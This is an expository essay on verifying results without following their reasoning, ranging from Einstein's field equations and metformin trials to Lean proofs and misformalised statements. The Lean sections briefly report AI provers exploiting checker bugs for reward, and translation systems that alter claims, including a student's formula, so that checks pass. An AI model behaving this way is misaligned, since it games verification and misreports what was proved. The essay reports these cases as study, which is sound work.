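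When k is even, k/2 is a whole number and the result is one of Balmer's lines. Odd values of k give lines that fall between them, such as the one at 541 nanometres for k = 7.

Astronomers had already observed these in-between lines and misidentified them. Edward Pickering, the director of the Harvard observatory, reported them in the star ζ Puppis in 1896 and attributed them to an element unknown on Earth (McEachern and Friedrich, 2024). Physicists later assigned them to hydrogen because of their simple numerical relation to Balmer's series, as Bohr noted in *The Spectra of Helium and Hydrogen* (1913). That was a reasonable guess from the numbers alone. Alfred Fowler had produced some of the lines in the laboratory, but he used a mixture of hydrogen and helium, so either element could have been the source.

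Fowler then objected that his measurements did not quite fit Bohr's rule, since the constant for the new lines was 4.0016 times R instead of 4 times. Bohr had treated the nucleus as too heavy to move. When he allowed it to move slightly, as a real nucleus must, the ratio was 4.0016. If Balmer's formula had been off by the same amount, someone using it could have adjusted B to fit but would not have known what the adjustment meant.

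### The equations in Einstein's notebook

Physicists used Balmer's formula for 28 years before Bohr explained it. Einstein, by contrast, wrote down equations that were largely right but abandoned them for almost three years because he could not see how they fitted with what he already knew.

By 1912 Einstein had concluded that gravity is a curvature of space and time. He still needed *field equations*, which state how much curvature a given distribution of matter produces, and to write them he needed the right mathematical measure of curvature. His friend Marcel Grossmann, a mathematician, pointed him to the Riemann tensor, which contains complete information about curvature in any system of coordinates. In a notebook from 1912–13, Einstein took a simpler quantity derived from it, the Ricci tensor, split it into two parts and labelled one of them the probable "gravitation tensor". According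 to *Arch and scaffold* (Janssen and Renn, 2015), this part gives the same field equations that he published on 4 November 1915.

Those were not yet the final equations, which he presented three weeks later:

- notebook and 4 November: Rᵢₘ = −κTᵢₘ
- 25 November: Gᵢₘ = −κ(Tᵢₘ − ½gᵢₘT)

Here Gᵢₘ is the whole Ricci tensor and Rᵢₘ is the part Einstein had split off. Tᵢₘ describes the matter, gᵢₘ describes the geometry, κ is a constant, and T is a single number calculated from Tᵢₘ. In suitable coordinates, Gᵢₘ and Rᵢₘ are equal, so the equations differ only in the last term, which is zero in empty space. The notebook equations were therefore correct for the space between the sun and the planets, but not inside the sun.

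Einstein dropped them because he thought they contradicted Newton. Newton's theory predicts the motions of falling stones and most planets very accurately, so any replacement has to give nearly the same predictions where gravity is weak and things move slowly. Physicists call this requirement the *Newtonian limit*. Newton's theory has one equation for one quantity, while Einstein's has ten equations for ten quantities. Most of the extra terms have to disappear in the limit, and whether they do depends on the coordinates.

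For example, on a square grid drawn on a flat sheet of paper, Pythagoras gives the distance s between two points as s² = Δx² + Δy². On a grid of circles and spokes, where r is the distance from the centre and θ the angle, the rule for two nearby points is s² = Δr² + r²Δθ². The paper and the distances are the same in both cases. Suppose someone has a general theory of distance that works on every grid, and wants to check that it agrees with Pythagoras. She can choose a square grid for the check and go back to circles afterwards. Choosing the grid only for the check is a *coordinate condition*. If she made the square grid part of the theory itself, which Janssen, Renn and their colleagues call a *coordinate restriction*, the theory would seem to fail for everyone who used circles.

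In the notebook Einstein found a condition that removed the unwanted terms and left Newton's law. On Janssen and Renn's reading, he then treated the condition as a restriction and took the shortened equations as his fundamental law. But he also wanted the theory to cover rotation, and hoped to count the outward push that a rider on a merry-go-round feels as a kind of gravity. Rotating coordinates violate his condition, so the shortened equations fail for the rider, although the full equations do not. In 1913 he and Grossmann published different equations, which historians call the *Entwurf* ("draft") equations. They had constructed these to agree with Newton and conserve energy, but the equations held in far fewer coordinate systems.

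Historians who studied the notebook together disagree about why Einstein made this mistake. Janssen and Renn (2004), in *Untying the Knot*, report the majority view that he did not yet understand coordinate conditions in the modern way. Norton (2005), in *What Was Einstein's "Fateful Prejudice"?*, finds that hard to believe. A few pages earlier in the notebook, Einstein had reduced the whole Ricci tensor to Newton's form by choosing special coordinates, and had noted, in Norton's translation, that the result "Holds for coordinates that satisfy" the condition. Norton suspects that Einstein understood the method but treated coordinate systems as real things, so that the special coordinates needed for Newton's law also had to support rotation. Einstein certainly made a similar mistake later in 1913, when he convinced himself that equations valid in all coordinates could not fix the gravitational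 field in an empty region.

Norton's explanation has the advantage of adding no new error to the list. However, no surviving calculation or letter directly confirms it, and he admits that explaining away missing evidence is dangerous. Janssen and Renn say that their reconstruction is compatible with either view. In both versions, Einstein required his equations to meet a condition that no correct equations could have met.

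Einstein had a second reason for giving them up, which he later called a "fateful prejudice". To check that energy was conserved, he described the gravitational field by a simple rate of change of the geometry. He needed the Christoffel symbol, which is a sum of three such terms, so a product of two symbols expands into nine terms. Norton thinks that Einstein balked at the calculation. Elsewhere in the notebook, Einstein tried adding a term in T to the equations for weak fields, as the final theory does, but rejected it because he wrongly expected space around a body at rest to be flat.

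In November 1915, after returning to the old equations, Einstein exchanged letters with David Hilbert, a Göttingen mathematician working on the same problem. On 18 November Einstein (1915) told him that the Riemann tensor made it easy to find equations that hold in all coordinates, but that "it was hard to recognize that these equations are a generalization" of Newton's law. He added that he and Grossmann had considered the correct equations three years earlier and had reluctantly given them up.

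Einstein stood to gain from telling Hilbert this, since it implied that he had been there first. He also wrote that Hilbert's equations agreed exactly with his own, although the editors of the Collected Papers of Albert Einstein note that Hilbert had doubted this five days earlier. The equations that Einstein called correct on 18 November were not final, since he added the term in T a week later. But the notebook confirms the main point, and Einstein (1915) repeated it on 28 November to Arnold Sommerfeld, who was not a rival, this time saying that the old equations had lacked the second term on the right. Hilbert presented his own theory on 20 November, but page proofs that surfaced in the 1990s show that it did not yet hold in all coordinates either.

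Janssen and Renn argue that Einstein came to see the connection he had missed by keeping most of the structure of his *Entwurf* theory and changing one part, replacing his old description of the gravitational field with the Christoffel symbols. On their account, this change gave him the notebook equations and a proof that energy is conserved. The usual account is that the *Entwurf* theory collapsed and he went back to the mathematics. Janssen and Renn concede that no document settles which step came first. If they are right, Einstein learned how to interpret the correct theory from his years of work on the incorrect *Entwurf* theory.

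Unlike the Einstein of the refusal story, the real Einstein had no assurance in 1912 that his equations were correct. Because he could not see how they led to Newton's law, he took his confusion as evidence against them. A test against observation might have stopped him from rejecting them. In 1913 he and his friend Michele Besso calculated how much the *Entwurf* theory would turn Mercury's orbit, and got 18 seconds of arc per century instead of the 43 that astronomers needed to explain. In November 1915 Einstein obtained 43, using equations for empty space that agree with those in the notebook. If he had tried the same calculation with the notebook equations in 1913, he would have had a strong reason to keep them, and the first step would have given him Newton's law.

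### What trials of metformin establish

Medicine relies on tests of this kind because doctors often have a treatment that works before anyone knows how. Metformin, for example, lowers blood sugar in people with type 2 diabetes. British doctors have prescribed it since the late 1950s and American doctors since the mid-1990s, but researchers still disagree about how it works. Most accept that it makes the liver release less sugar. For years the favoured explanation was that it switches on AMPK, an enzyme that responds when a cell runs short of energy. But in 2010 Marc Foretz and colleagues reported that metformin still lowered blood sugar in mice whose livers lacked this enzyme. Other proposed explanations involve different steps in the cell's energy supply, or effects in the gut.

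Doctors rely on randomised trials in place of a known mechanism. The UK Prospective Diabetes Study, which published its metformin results in 1998, randomly assigned 342 overweight patients with newly diagnosed diabetes to metformin and 411 to conventional treatment, mainly diet. Random assignment should have made the groups alike in age, habits and everything else, including things nobody measured. Over about ten years, the risk of death was 36 per cent lower in the metformin group. Because treatment was the only systematic difference between the groups, the trial is good evidence that metformin caused the reduction, whatever the mechanism.

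The trial supports this only for patients and treatments like those it compared. Another part of the study looked at 537 patients who were already taking a sulphonylurea, an older diabetes drug. Deaths related to diabetes were 96 per cent more frequent among those given metformin as well. The plausible range was wide, from 2 to 275 per cent, and the result may have been due to chance. Nobody knew enough about how metformin works to rule out a harmful interaction by reasoning, so doctors had to wait for more data. They now often prescribe the two drugs together.

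A patient who resembles those in the trials can usually take metformin safely even though researchers don't agree on how it works. Regular blood tests show whether her sugar is falling, and if it isn't, her doctor can change the prescription. The main exception is a rare build-up of lactic acid in the blood, which can kill. To avoid it, doctors rely on knowing that the kidneys remove metformin from the body. The drug can accumulate when the kidneys fail, so doctors do not give it to patients with severe kidney disease.

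A chemist who wants to improve metformin is in a weaker position. No trial of metformin could have revealed that phenformin, a close chemical relative also prescribed for diabetes, caused a build-up of lactic acid much more often. The American authorities took phenformin off the general market in the late 1970s.

New uses are uncertain for the same reason. Several studies of medical records found that diabetics who took metformin had less cancer, or survived longer with it, than those who did not. Researchers then gave metformin or a placebo to more than 3,600 people with breast cancer who did not have diabetes. In 2022 they reported that the drug had not helped patients live longer without the cancer returning. Even accurate records could have misled anyone who used them to choose a treatment, because diabetics who take metformin may differ from those who don't in many other ways.

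### The pneumonia model that rated asthma patients low-risk

In the 1990s, American researchers trained several computer models to predict which pneumonia patients would die. They hoped hospitals could then admit high-risk patients and treat the rest at home. Caruana and colleagues (2015) describe the project in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*. The most accurate model was a neural network. In 86 per cent of pairs made up of one patient who had died and one who had survived, it assigned the higher risk to the patient who had died. Logistic regression, a standard statistical method, did so in 77 per cent.

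Another model in the project produced readable rules, including one that asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of dying. Doctors knew that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, but the rule described the records correctly. Hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where treatment was so effective that they died less often than patients without asthma.

Some invented numbers show what would have gone wrong. Suppose 5 per cent of asthma patients die in intensive care, 20 per cent would die without it, and 10 per cent of all other patients die. If 98 per cent of asthma patients go to intensive care, their recorded death rate is

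0.98 × 5% + 0.02 × 20% = 5.3%

A model trained on these records rates asthma patients at about half the risk of everyone else. A hospital that uses the model to choose whom to send home will discharge them, and their death rate will rise towards 20 per cent.

The model answers a question about *prediction*: given that a patient has asthma, and that doctors treat her as they do now, how likely is she to die? The hospital needs the answer to a question about *intervention*: how likely is she to die if we send her home? The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced a notation that keeps these apart:

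P(death | asthma)

P(death | asthma, do(send home))

In the example, the first quantity is 5.3 per cent and the second is 20 per cent. They differ because asthma makes pneumonia worse but also leads doctors to provide better care. Sending the patient home removes that care but not the asthma. Similarly, a smell of hot plastic predicts an electrical fire, but opening a window to clear the smell does not make the fire less likely.

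The usual test of a model, which checks its predictions against records kept back during training, would not have caught the problem. The asthma patients in those records had also gone to intensive care, so the predictions of low risk would have looked right. The test therefore could not show how asthma patients would fare under the treatment the hospital planned for them. More records of the same kind would hardly have helped, because so few of them would have been for asthma patients whom doctors had sent home. A hospital that adopted the model might have noticed the mistake only when patients died.

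The researchers decided not to use the neural network on patients because it had probably learned the same pattern about asthma and might have learned others that nobody had spotted. Caruana and colleagues later built a model that shows the effect of each factor as a separate graph, so that doctors can find a suspicious effect and remove it. This is an improvement, but removing the effect of asthma only makes the model treat these patients like everyone else. In the example, it would put their risk at around 10 per cent, which is half the risk they would face at home.

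The original model could have been adequate for another purpose. A hospital that wanted to estimate how many of next winter's pneumonia patients would die under its existing care could have used the low figure for asthma as it was, and correcting that figure would have made the forecast worse.

Finding out whether an intervention works does not always require knowing its mechanism, since a trial can test it directly, as with metformin. For the asthma patients, a trial would have meant sending people home at random when doctors already had good reason to think that doing so could kill them. Without a trial, the hospital had to rely on people who knew why so few of these patients had died.

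## Checking a result without following the reasoning

Anyone who can calculate can check some answers without knowing where they came from, whereas confirming the pneumonia model's advice requires a trial or an expert.

### Cole's factorisation

In 1644 the French friar Marin Mersenne published a list of exponents p for which, he claimed, 2ᵖ − 1 is a prime number. The list included 67. In 1903 Frank Nelson Cole, a mathematician at Columbia University, showed that it should not have:

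2⁶⁷ − 1 = 147,573,952,589,676,412,927 = 193,707,721 × 761,838,257,287

According to the Mathematical Association of America (MAA), Cole presented this to a meeting in New York without speaking, by working out both sides for the audience. When the mathematician E. T. Bell later asked how long the search had taken, Cole replied, "Three years of Sundays." Bell's account may be embellished. The draft essay *How Cole factored 2^67* points out that it makes the result sound more surprising than it was, since mathematicians already had reason to think Mersenne was wrong about 67.

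To check Cole's claim by long multiplication takes 9 × 12 = 108 products of single digits and some adding up. To find the factors by trying one prime after another would take more than ten million divisions. Cole (1903), in *On the Factoring of Large Numbers*, describes a cleverer search. He worked out what form a factor must have and sifted the first sixteen million numbers, without success. He then looked for two squares whose difference is 2⁶⁷ − 1, because

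x² − y² = (x − y)(x + y)

Cole narrowed x down to a few dozen series of candidates by using rules about the remainders it must leave when divided by small numbers. One series was 1,323,536,760k + 1,160,932,384, and more rules of the same kind pointed to k = 287. That gives x = 381,015,982,504 and y = 380,822,274,783, and their difference and sum are the two factors. Multiplying the factors together shows none of this work, and would be just as convincing if Cole had guessed them.

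Before Cole, the French mathematician Édouard Lucas had announced that, according to his calculations, neither 2⁶⁷ − 1 nor 2⁸⁹ − 1 is prime. His method could show that a number has factors without finding them, so readers had to repeat a long calculation or take his word for it. They couldn't tell from the announcement that he was right about 2⁶⁷ − 1 but wrong about 2⁸⁹ − 1, which R. E. Powers proved prime in 1911.

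### Short certificates and a very long proof

Cole's two factors are a *certificate*, or extra data that makes an answer quick to check. Computer scientists use the name NP for the class of yes-or-no questions whose "yes" answers all have one. More exactly, a question is in NP if there is a checking program V such that, for every input x,

the answer for x is yes ⇔ there is a certificate c that makes V(x, c) accept

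The length of c and the running time of V may grow no faster than some fixed power of the length of x. The definition puts no limit on the time needed to find c. Trying every string of n binary digits takes 2ⁿ attempts, which is more than 10³⁰ for n = 100. Most researchers believe that some questions in NP have no quick method of finding an answer, but nobody has proved it.

Factoring shows how hard it is to be sure that a problem is difficult. The inventors of the RSA cipher relied on the fact that computers can easily multiply two large primes but have great difficulty recovering them from the product. In the 1970s they published a 129-digit product as a challenge. According to Willamette University's *Factoring Challenge Conquered*, they expected factoring it to take 40 quadrillion years with the methods and computers of the time. A team finished in 1994, using a method invented by Pomerance,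 who describes it in *A Tale of Two Sieves*. The estimate was badly wrong, but anyone could have easily checked a proposed pair of factors at any time by multiplying them.

A certificate shows that a solution exists. Showing that no solution exists is sometimes just as easy. The equation 6x + 9y = 1000 has no solution in whole numbers, because 3 divides the left side but not 1000. But for many questions, nobody knows a short proof that the answer is no.

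A Pythagorean triple is three whole numbers, such as 3, 4 and 5, for which a² + b² = c². Suppose we want to colour every number from 1 to n red or blue so that no triple is all one colour. Heule, Kullmann and Marek (2016), in *Solving and Verifying the boolean Pythagorean Triples problem via Cube-and-Conquer*, proved that this is possible for n = 7,824 and impossible for n = 7,825. The certificate for the first claim is a list of colours that a computer can check in a second, but to prove the second they had to rule out 2⁷⁸²⁵ colourings.

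They gave each number i a variable xᵢ, which is true if i is red and false if it is blue. The triple 3, 4, 5 then gives two constraints:

x₃ or x₄ or x₅

not-x₃ or not-x₄ or not-x₅

The first constraint rules out three blues, and the second rules out three reds. A program called a SAT solver looks for values that satisfy all such constraints together. Heule and colleagues split the problem into a million cases and ran the solver on 800 processor cores for two days, using about 35,000 hours of processor time. The solver found no colouring and recorded a proof that none exists. The proof is a list of further constraints, and a checking program applies a fixed rule to each one to ensure that adding it cannot make a solvable problem unsolvable. Nothing can satisfy the last constraint, so the original problem had no solution either.

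This proof takes up almost 200 terabytes, and checking it took about 16,000 hours. Heule and colleagues published a 68-gigabyte file from which others can regenerate it. They also found a short account of the final step. In every successful colouring of the numbers up to 7,824, the numbers 5,180 and 5,865 have one colour and 625 and 7,800 have the other. Since

5180² + 5865² = 7825² = 625² + 7800²

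the number 7,825 can have neither colour. Anyone can check these sums by hand, but only the computer search shows that every successful colouring has this pattern.

### How a proof assistant works

The triples problem comes down to finitely many cases, but most theorems cover infinitely many. To check those by machine, people write a *formal proof*, in which every step follows fixed rules, in a program called a *proof assistant*. Here is the rule about odd numbers, with its proof by induction, in the proof assistant Lean:

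```
theorem odd_sum (n : ℕ) :
    ∑ i ∈ Finset.range n, (2 * i + 1) = n ^ 2 := by
  induction n with
  | zero => simp
  | succ k ih => rw [Finset.sum_range_succ, ih]; ring
```

Everything before `:= by` is the statement that for every natural number n, the numbers 2i + 1, with i running from 0 to n − 1, add up to n². The rest is the pupil's induction. The `zero` line covers n = 0. The last line splits off the final odd number, uses the rule for k, and uses `ring`, a small algebra program, to confirm that k² + (2k + 1) = (k + 1)².

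Nobody has to trust `ring` or the other commands. They produce a *proof term*, an expression that spells out every inference, and a small program called the *kernel* checks this term against the statement. In Lean, a proof of "if A, then B" is a function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B. For "if A and B, then B and A", the proof term is

```
fun h => ⟨h.2, h.1⟩
```

Here h is a proof of "A and B", which consists of a proof of A followed by a proof of B. The function returns the same two proofs in the opposite order. The kernel checks that each part is the right kind for its place. If `ring` produced a false step because of a bug, the kernel would reject the term. For the same reason, it doesn't matter whether a person or a language model wrote the proof.

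A user who accepts the result still relies on four things:

- The kernel has to apply its rules correctly. It is far smaller than the rest of the system, and Lean can export a proof for an independently written program to check again.
- The axioms have to be acceptable. Lean's library uses three standard ones, and a command lists those on which a given theorem depends. This matters because a user can add a false axiom, or write `sorry`, a placeholder that stands in for a missing proof.
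- The hardware has to run the program correctly. Repeating the check on another machine makes an accidental error very unlikely.
- The statement has to say what people think it says.

The blog post *Automation and Validation* argues that a bug in the kernel is a remote danger, since a faulty proof would have to contain exactly the mistake that exploits it. This argument is convincing for honest mistakes, but less so for AI systems trained with a reward for every proof the checker accepts, because that training also rewards exploiting a bug. People who test these systems already take precautions. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) lists loopholes that call for stricter test set-ups and patched versions of Lean, and *Theory-Scale Auto-Formalization of Logic for Computer Science* (2026) describes a test that rejects any submission that introduces a new axiom.

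### The four-colour theorem and the Kepler conjecture

Two famous proofs show what formal checking can add. The four-colour theorem says that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring countries differ. Alfred Kempe published a proof in 1879, and mathematicians accepted it for eleven years until Percy Heawood found a gap. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the theorem by reducing it to nearly two thousand map fragments and having a computer check each one. Many mathematicians were uneasy about the program, but readers kept finding small errors in the proof's hundreds of pages of hand-checked cases.

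In 2005 Georges Gonthier completed a formal proof of the four color theorem in the proof assistant Coq, now called Rocq. The proof covered both the mathematical argument and the computer's calculations, so people could rely on Coq's kernel instead of trusting a separate program or checking the cases by eye.

Johannes Kepler claimed in 1611 that no arrangement of equal balls fills more space than a greengrocer's pyramid of oranges, which fills π/√18, or about 74 per cent. In 1998 Thomas Hales announced a proof consisting of about three hundred pages of text and a large body of computer code. A panel of referees worked on it for years and reported that they were 99 per cent certain it was right, but could not check all the calculations. Hales then started a project, Flyspeck, to produce a formal proof, which he and his colleagues finished in 2014. Few experts doubted the theorem by then, so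 the formal proof mainly removed the small remaining doubt and the need to rely on referees.

Heule and colleagues point out that mathematicians had devised the core of Hales's argument before a machine checked it, whereas a solver's proof like theirs is, to a human reader, "a giant heap of random information".

### A proof of the wrong statement

The kernel checks a proof against a formal statement, but it cannot check whether the statement says what people meant. The statement serves as a *specification*, the exact claim being checked, and a person has to judge whether it is the right one. Even the triples proof depends on this judgement. *Efficient Certified Resolution Proof Checking* (2016) describes how a second team solved the problem again and checked 389 terabytes of proof with a program they had formally proved correct. They still claimed the theorem only "provided that its encoding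 as a propositional formula is correct". In the original project, the program that wrote out the constraints was 19 lines long, short enough for a person to read.

Small changes in the wording of a formal statement can change its meaning. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) gives three Lean versions of the calculus theorem that a continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum. A compact set is, roughly, one that includes its end points and does not go on for ever. In the first version, which is correct, some point x in the set has a value at least as high as that of every point y. The second is false because it omits the condition that the set contains at least one point. The third reverses the order, so that for every y there is some x whose value is at least as high. That is true of any function, since we can choose x = y. Lean accepts all three as well-formed statements, and it would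 accept a one-line proof of the third. Someone who saw only the theorem's name and a successful check would think that the machine had proved the calculus theorem.

Contradictory assumptions cause a more drastic failure. Suppose an engineer wants to prove that a train always stops before a red signal. Let d be the distance at which the driver first sees the signal and s the distance the train needs to stop. She knows that d is at least 800 metres and at most 2 kilometres, but forgets to convert the kilometres:

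```
theorem stops_in_time (d s : ℕ)
    (h₁ : 800 ≤ d) (h₂ : d ≤ 2) : s < d := by
  omega
```

Lean accepts this. The command `omega`, which handles simple arithmetic, derives a contradiction because no number is both at least 800 and at most 2, and any conclusion follows from a contradiction. If P is true, then "P or Q" is true for any Q; if P is also false, then Q must be true. Lean would equally accept a proof that d < s, so that the train always runs past the signal. Both theorems are correct, but they apply only to trains whose d satisfies both assumptions, and no such trains exist. The engineer could discover the mistake by looking for a single value of d that meets both assumptions. If she tried d = 1200, for example, she would see that it is not at most 2.

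Other failures come from conventions in the library. Lean's natural numbers are 0, 1, 2 and so on, and subtracting one from another has to give a natural number. When the true answer would be negative, the result is 0, so 2 − 3 = 0. Suppose a bank wants proof that its software never loses money, and someone writes the requirement as

paid_in − paid_out = 0

With ordinary numbers, this means that the two amounts are equal, but with Lean's natural numbers it means only that the bank paid out at least as much as it took in. A program that pays out three pounds for every two it receives would pass. Writing "paid_in = paid_out" avoids the problem, as does using integers, which include negative numbers.

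Both kinds of mistake occur in practice. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* reports an audit of five collections of problems that researchers use to test theorem-proving programs. The audit found assumptions that contradict one another, and in two of the collections subtraction had silently changed the meaning of several problems. A system that solved those problems had proved something different from what the original problems intended.

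### How often machine-written statements miss the meaning

People make these mistakes too. *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (2025) re-examined a set of school-level competition problems that many researchers had used for years to test AI systems, and found an error in about 40 per cent of the formal statements.

*Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues, 2026) tested eight systems on translating 227 statements from university textbooks into Lean. A translation passed if Lean accepted it as well formed and two language models, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, each gave it at least 9 out of 10 for matching the original. The most successful system was an agent built on GPT-5.2 that could revise its drafts in response to Lean's error messages. Lean accepted 87.2 per cent of its translations, but only 57.7 per cent also passed the two judges.

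Three people then examined all 67 of the agent's statements that Lean had accepted and the judges had rejected. By majority vote, they confirmed 54 as mistranslations and found the other 13 faithful. At least 54 of the agent's 198 well-formed statements, or 27 per cent, therefore did not say what the textbook said. This was partly because of the error messages. They helped the agent produce many more well-formed statements, but nearly half of the extra ones did not match the textbook's meaning, since one way to fix a compiler error is to change the claim.

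Newer models seem much better. When GPT-5.2 judged translations by GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, it rejected 54 well-formed ones, but a closer review classified only 4 of these as real errors. This result is less secure than the earlier figure, because the reviewers were language models and one of them was Claude Opus 5.5. The reviewing models had agreed well with people on 69 earlier rejections, but those came from other systems. The review also covered only rejected statements, so it would have missed any errors in the ones GPT-5.2 accepted. In addition, textbook statements use standard definitions, which new research may not.

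An average error rate can also hide where the errors fall. *LeanSide* (2026) describes a system that translates each step of a student's written proof into Lean. Experts judged that it had misrepresented 18 of 1,038 correct steps and 22 of 117 incorrect ones. In the most common kind of failure, the student had made a small slip, such as leaving out a matrix operation, and Lean would not accept the faulty formula. The system then corrected the formula, despite an instruction to preserve the student's meaning, so the check passed for a claim the student had not made. Someone using such a system to find mistakes would therefore get the least reliable results on the steps that contain them.

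Care can greatly reduce the errors. In *M2F* (2026), a human expert compared every textbook theorem in the system's test set with its source and found no statement that needed changing. The project did not accept a language model's approval as a substitute, because a reviewing model may miss the same errors as the model that wrote the statement.

*Formal Conjectures* (2026) describes further safeguards for a collection of 7,559 formal statements, many of them open problems, which Google DeepMind researchers maintain with outside mathematicians. Contributors have corrected 291 misformalised statements, but nobody knows how many remain, so the error rate is unknown. The project encourages contributors who introduce a definition to prove simple facts that should follow from it, much as our engineer could have tested her assumptions with one train. Programs also search for proofs and disproofs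 of the conjectures, and an unexpected success is usually due to a faulty statement.

Sometimes the problem itself is misstated. Several attempts to formalise one of Paul Erdős's problems showed that the published wording lacked necessary conditions. The Lean statement of another Erdős problem contained an unintended extra assumption. By luck, the machine's proof did not use that assumption, so the proof also worked for the intended problem.

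Another advantage of the collection is that claimants cannot adjust a statement to suit their proof if experts agreed on the statement before anyone claimed to have proved it. Mathematicians relied on this to confirm several of the results announced in 2026.

A program can sometimes prove that two formal statements are equivalent, so that a person has to read only one of them. But it cannot prove that a formal statement matches what someone intended, so a person still has to judge that. Weatherall and Wolfson (2026), in *Correctness, Artificial Intelligence, and the Epistemic Value of Mathematical Proof*, quote the logician Jeremy Avigad, who thinks that mathematicians who are good at logic and willing to make the effort can usually agree that a particular formal version captures the theorem they have in mind. The three people who reviewed translations for Zhang and colleagues did not always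 agree. In one case they disagreed about whether a statement may leave a property implicit when Lean's definitions already supply it.

Still, this judgement is much easier than following the proof. The statement about odd numbers is one line, and a theorem with a million-line proof may have a ten-line statement. The reader must also look up the definitions the statement uses, and the definitions those depend on, but can ignore everything used only in the proof.

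### Results that no program can verify

Some results outside pure mathematics can be checked the same way. Programmers have proved that the operating-system kernel seL4 does what its specification requires. Chip designers can prove that a circuit multiplies correctly. A circuit that multiplies two 64-bit numbers has 2¹²⁸ possible inputs, too many to test one by one, but a proof covers them all.

Such proofs apply to the physical world only as far as their assumptions do. *Automation and Validation* describes collision-avoidance software that its author examined while working for Amazon's drone programme. The developers had formally verified the software, but the guarantee held only for objects flying at exactly constant velocity and exactly the same altitude. The paper points out that aircraft able to fly this way would not need the software. Even a flawless proof under these assumptions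 would not show what would happen in a gust of wind.

Where nobody has a proof, tests can give weaker support. Suppose a program gives wrong answers for 1 per cent of inputs. The probability that it passes 300 randomly chosen tests is

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

If a system passes about 300 tests without a failure, we have fairly good evidence that it fails less than 1 per cent of the time. To show with the same confidence that it fails less than once in a million, we would need about three million tests. Both conclusions hold only if the inputs in use resemble those in the tests.

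Random testing can be far more powerful when we can prove that it is likely to expose any error. Suppose a machine multiplies two large matrices (tables of numbers), A and B, and reports the product C. Rūsiņš Freivalds found a way to check C without repeating the multiplication. Choose a random column r of zeros and ones, and compare A(Br) with Cr, which takes much less work. If C is wrong anywhere, the two differ at least half the time. After twenty rounds with a new random r each time, any wrong product has less than one chance in a million of passing every round.

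A *consistency check* tests something that must be true if the answer is right but could also be true if it is wrong. An old example is casting out nines. The digits of 193,707,721 add up to 37, which leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 9. The digits of Cole's other factor add up to 64, which also leaves 1. The product must therefore leave 1 × 1 = 1, and it does, because its digits add up to 109. If Cole had miscopied a single digit, this check would almost always have caught the error. But it would have missed a swap of the last two digits of a factor, because the digits would still have had the same sum.

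These methods can check only part of most empirical claims. A program can prove what follows from a model of the liver, but only experiments can show whether metformin acts on a real liver as the model assumes. Strategic and long-term claims are even harder to check. A government that asks whether a treaty will prevent a war can sign the treaty only once, and may wait decades to find out. It has no certificate to examine and no set of similar cases from which to draw random tests. It can still check a machine's forecasts for consistency. If the machine gives a 60 per cent chance of war by 2040 and a 50 per cent chance of war by 2050, at least one figure is wrong, because every war that starts by 2040 also starts by 2050. If the second figure were 70 per cent, the forecasts would be consistent, but both could still be far from the truth.

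## What a checked proof can leave unexplained

A patient reader can check every step of a mathematical proof, find no errors, and still have no idea why the theorem is true. The number theorist Don Zagier published a well-known proof of this kind in 1990.

Pierre de Fermat claimed in the 17th century that every prime number of the form 4k + 1 is the sum of two squares. For example, 5 = 1² + 2², 13 = 3² + 2² and 17 = 1² + 4². Leonhard Euler later proved it, and Zagier's proof is one sentence long.

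### Zagier's one-sentence proof

To follow the proof for p = 13, list every way of choosing positive whole numbers x, y and z so that

x² + 4yz = 13

Since x has to be odd and less than 4, there are only three solutions: (1, 3, 1), (1, 1, 3) and (3, 1, 1). A solution with y = z is enough to prove the theorem, because 4yz is then the square of 2y. Zagier shows that one must exist without looking for it. He starts with a rule that turns each solution into a solution:

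- if x < y − z, replace it with (x + 2z, z, y − x − z);
- if y − z < x < 2y, replace it with (2y − x, y, x − y + z);
- if x > 2y, replace it with (x − 2y, x − y + z, y).

The first line turns (1, 3, 1) into (3, 1, 1), and the third line turns it back. The second line leaves (1, 1, 3) unchanged. The solutions therefore form pairs with one left over, so their number is odd.

Swapping y and z also pairs off solutions, but since the number of solutions is odd, the swap must leave at least one unchanged, and in that one y = z. Here that solution is (3, 1, 1), which gives 13 = 3² + 2².

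For other primes of this form, a reader has to confirm that the rule always produces a solution, that using it twice leads back to the start, and that it leaves exactly one solution unchanged. Only the second line can leave a solution unchanged, and it does so when x = y. The equation then becomes x(x + 4z) = p. Because p is prime, x must be 1, which leaves only (1, 1, k). The cases x = y − z and x = 2y never come up, since p would then be a square or a multiple of 4. The rest is school algebra. For the first line, for instance,

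(x + 2z)² + 4z(y − x − z) = x² + 4yz

None of this indicates where the rule came from. Zagier found it by shortening a proof by Roger Heath-Brown, but he left that derivation out of his one-sentence proof. *Beyond World Models* (Gupta and Pruthi, 2026), a paper on whether AI models understand things, uses Zagier's proof as an example because many mathematicians can verify it easily but struggle to understand it.

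### The windmill picture

In 2007 Alexander Spivak, in notes for a mathematics circle in Moscow, published a picture that makes the rule look natural. The quantity x² + 4yz is the area of a square of side x with four rectangles around it, each measuring y by z, like the sails of a windmill. The edge of length y lies along the square, starting at a corner. Here are two of the solutions for 13, with # for the square and a letter for each sail:

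```
 (3,1,1)         (1,3,1)

. a . . .       . a . . .
. # # # b       . a b b b
. # # # .       . a # c .
d # # # .       d d d c .
. . . c .       . . . c .
```

The two windmills have the same outline, which has four inward corners. If we extend one of the two edges at each corner into the shape, we cut off four short sails and get the windmill on the left. If we extend the other edge, we get the one on the right. Zagier's rule amounts to keeping the outline and cutting it the other way, which is why using it twice gives back the original windmill.

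The third solution, (1, 1, 3), is a cross:

```
. . . a . . .
. . . a . . .
. . . a . . .
d d d # b b b
. . . c . . .
. . . c . . .
. . . c . . .
```

In a cross, both ways of extending the edges produce the same four cuts, so a cross has no partner. A cross whose arms have width x has area x(x + 4z), and if that area is prime, x must be 1. So there is exactly one cross, and the number of windmills is odd. Swapping y and z rotates each sail by 90 degrees, which leaves the windmill unchanged only if the sails are square. Four square sails of side y form a square of side 2y.

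The picture also makes it easier to work out what happens when p is not prime. The number 21 has the form 4k + 1, but it is 3 × 7, so there is a second cross, with arms of width 3. That makes four windmills, an even number, and they can all pair off when the sails turn. In fact, 21 is not a sum of two squares.

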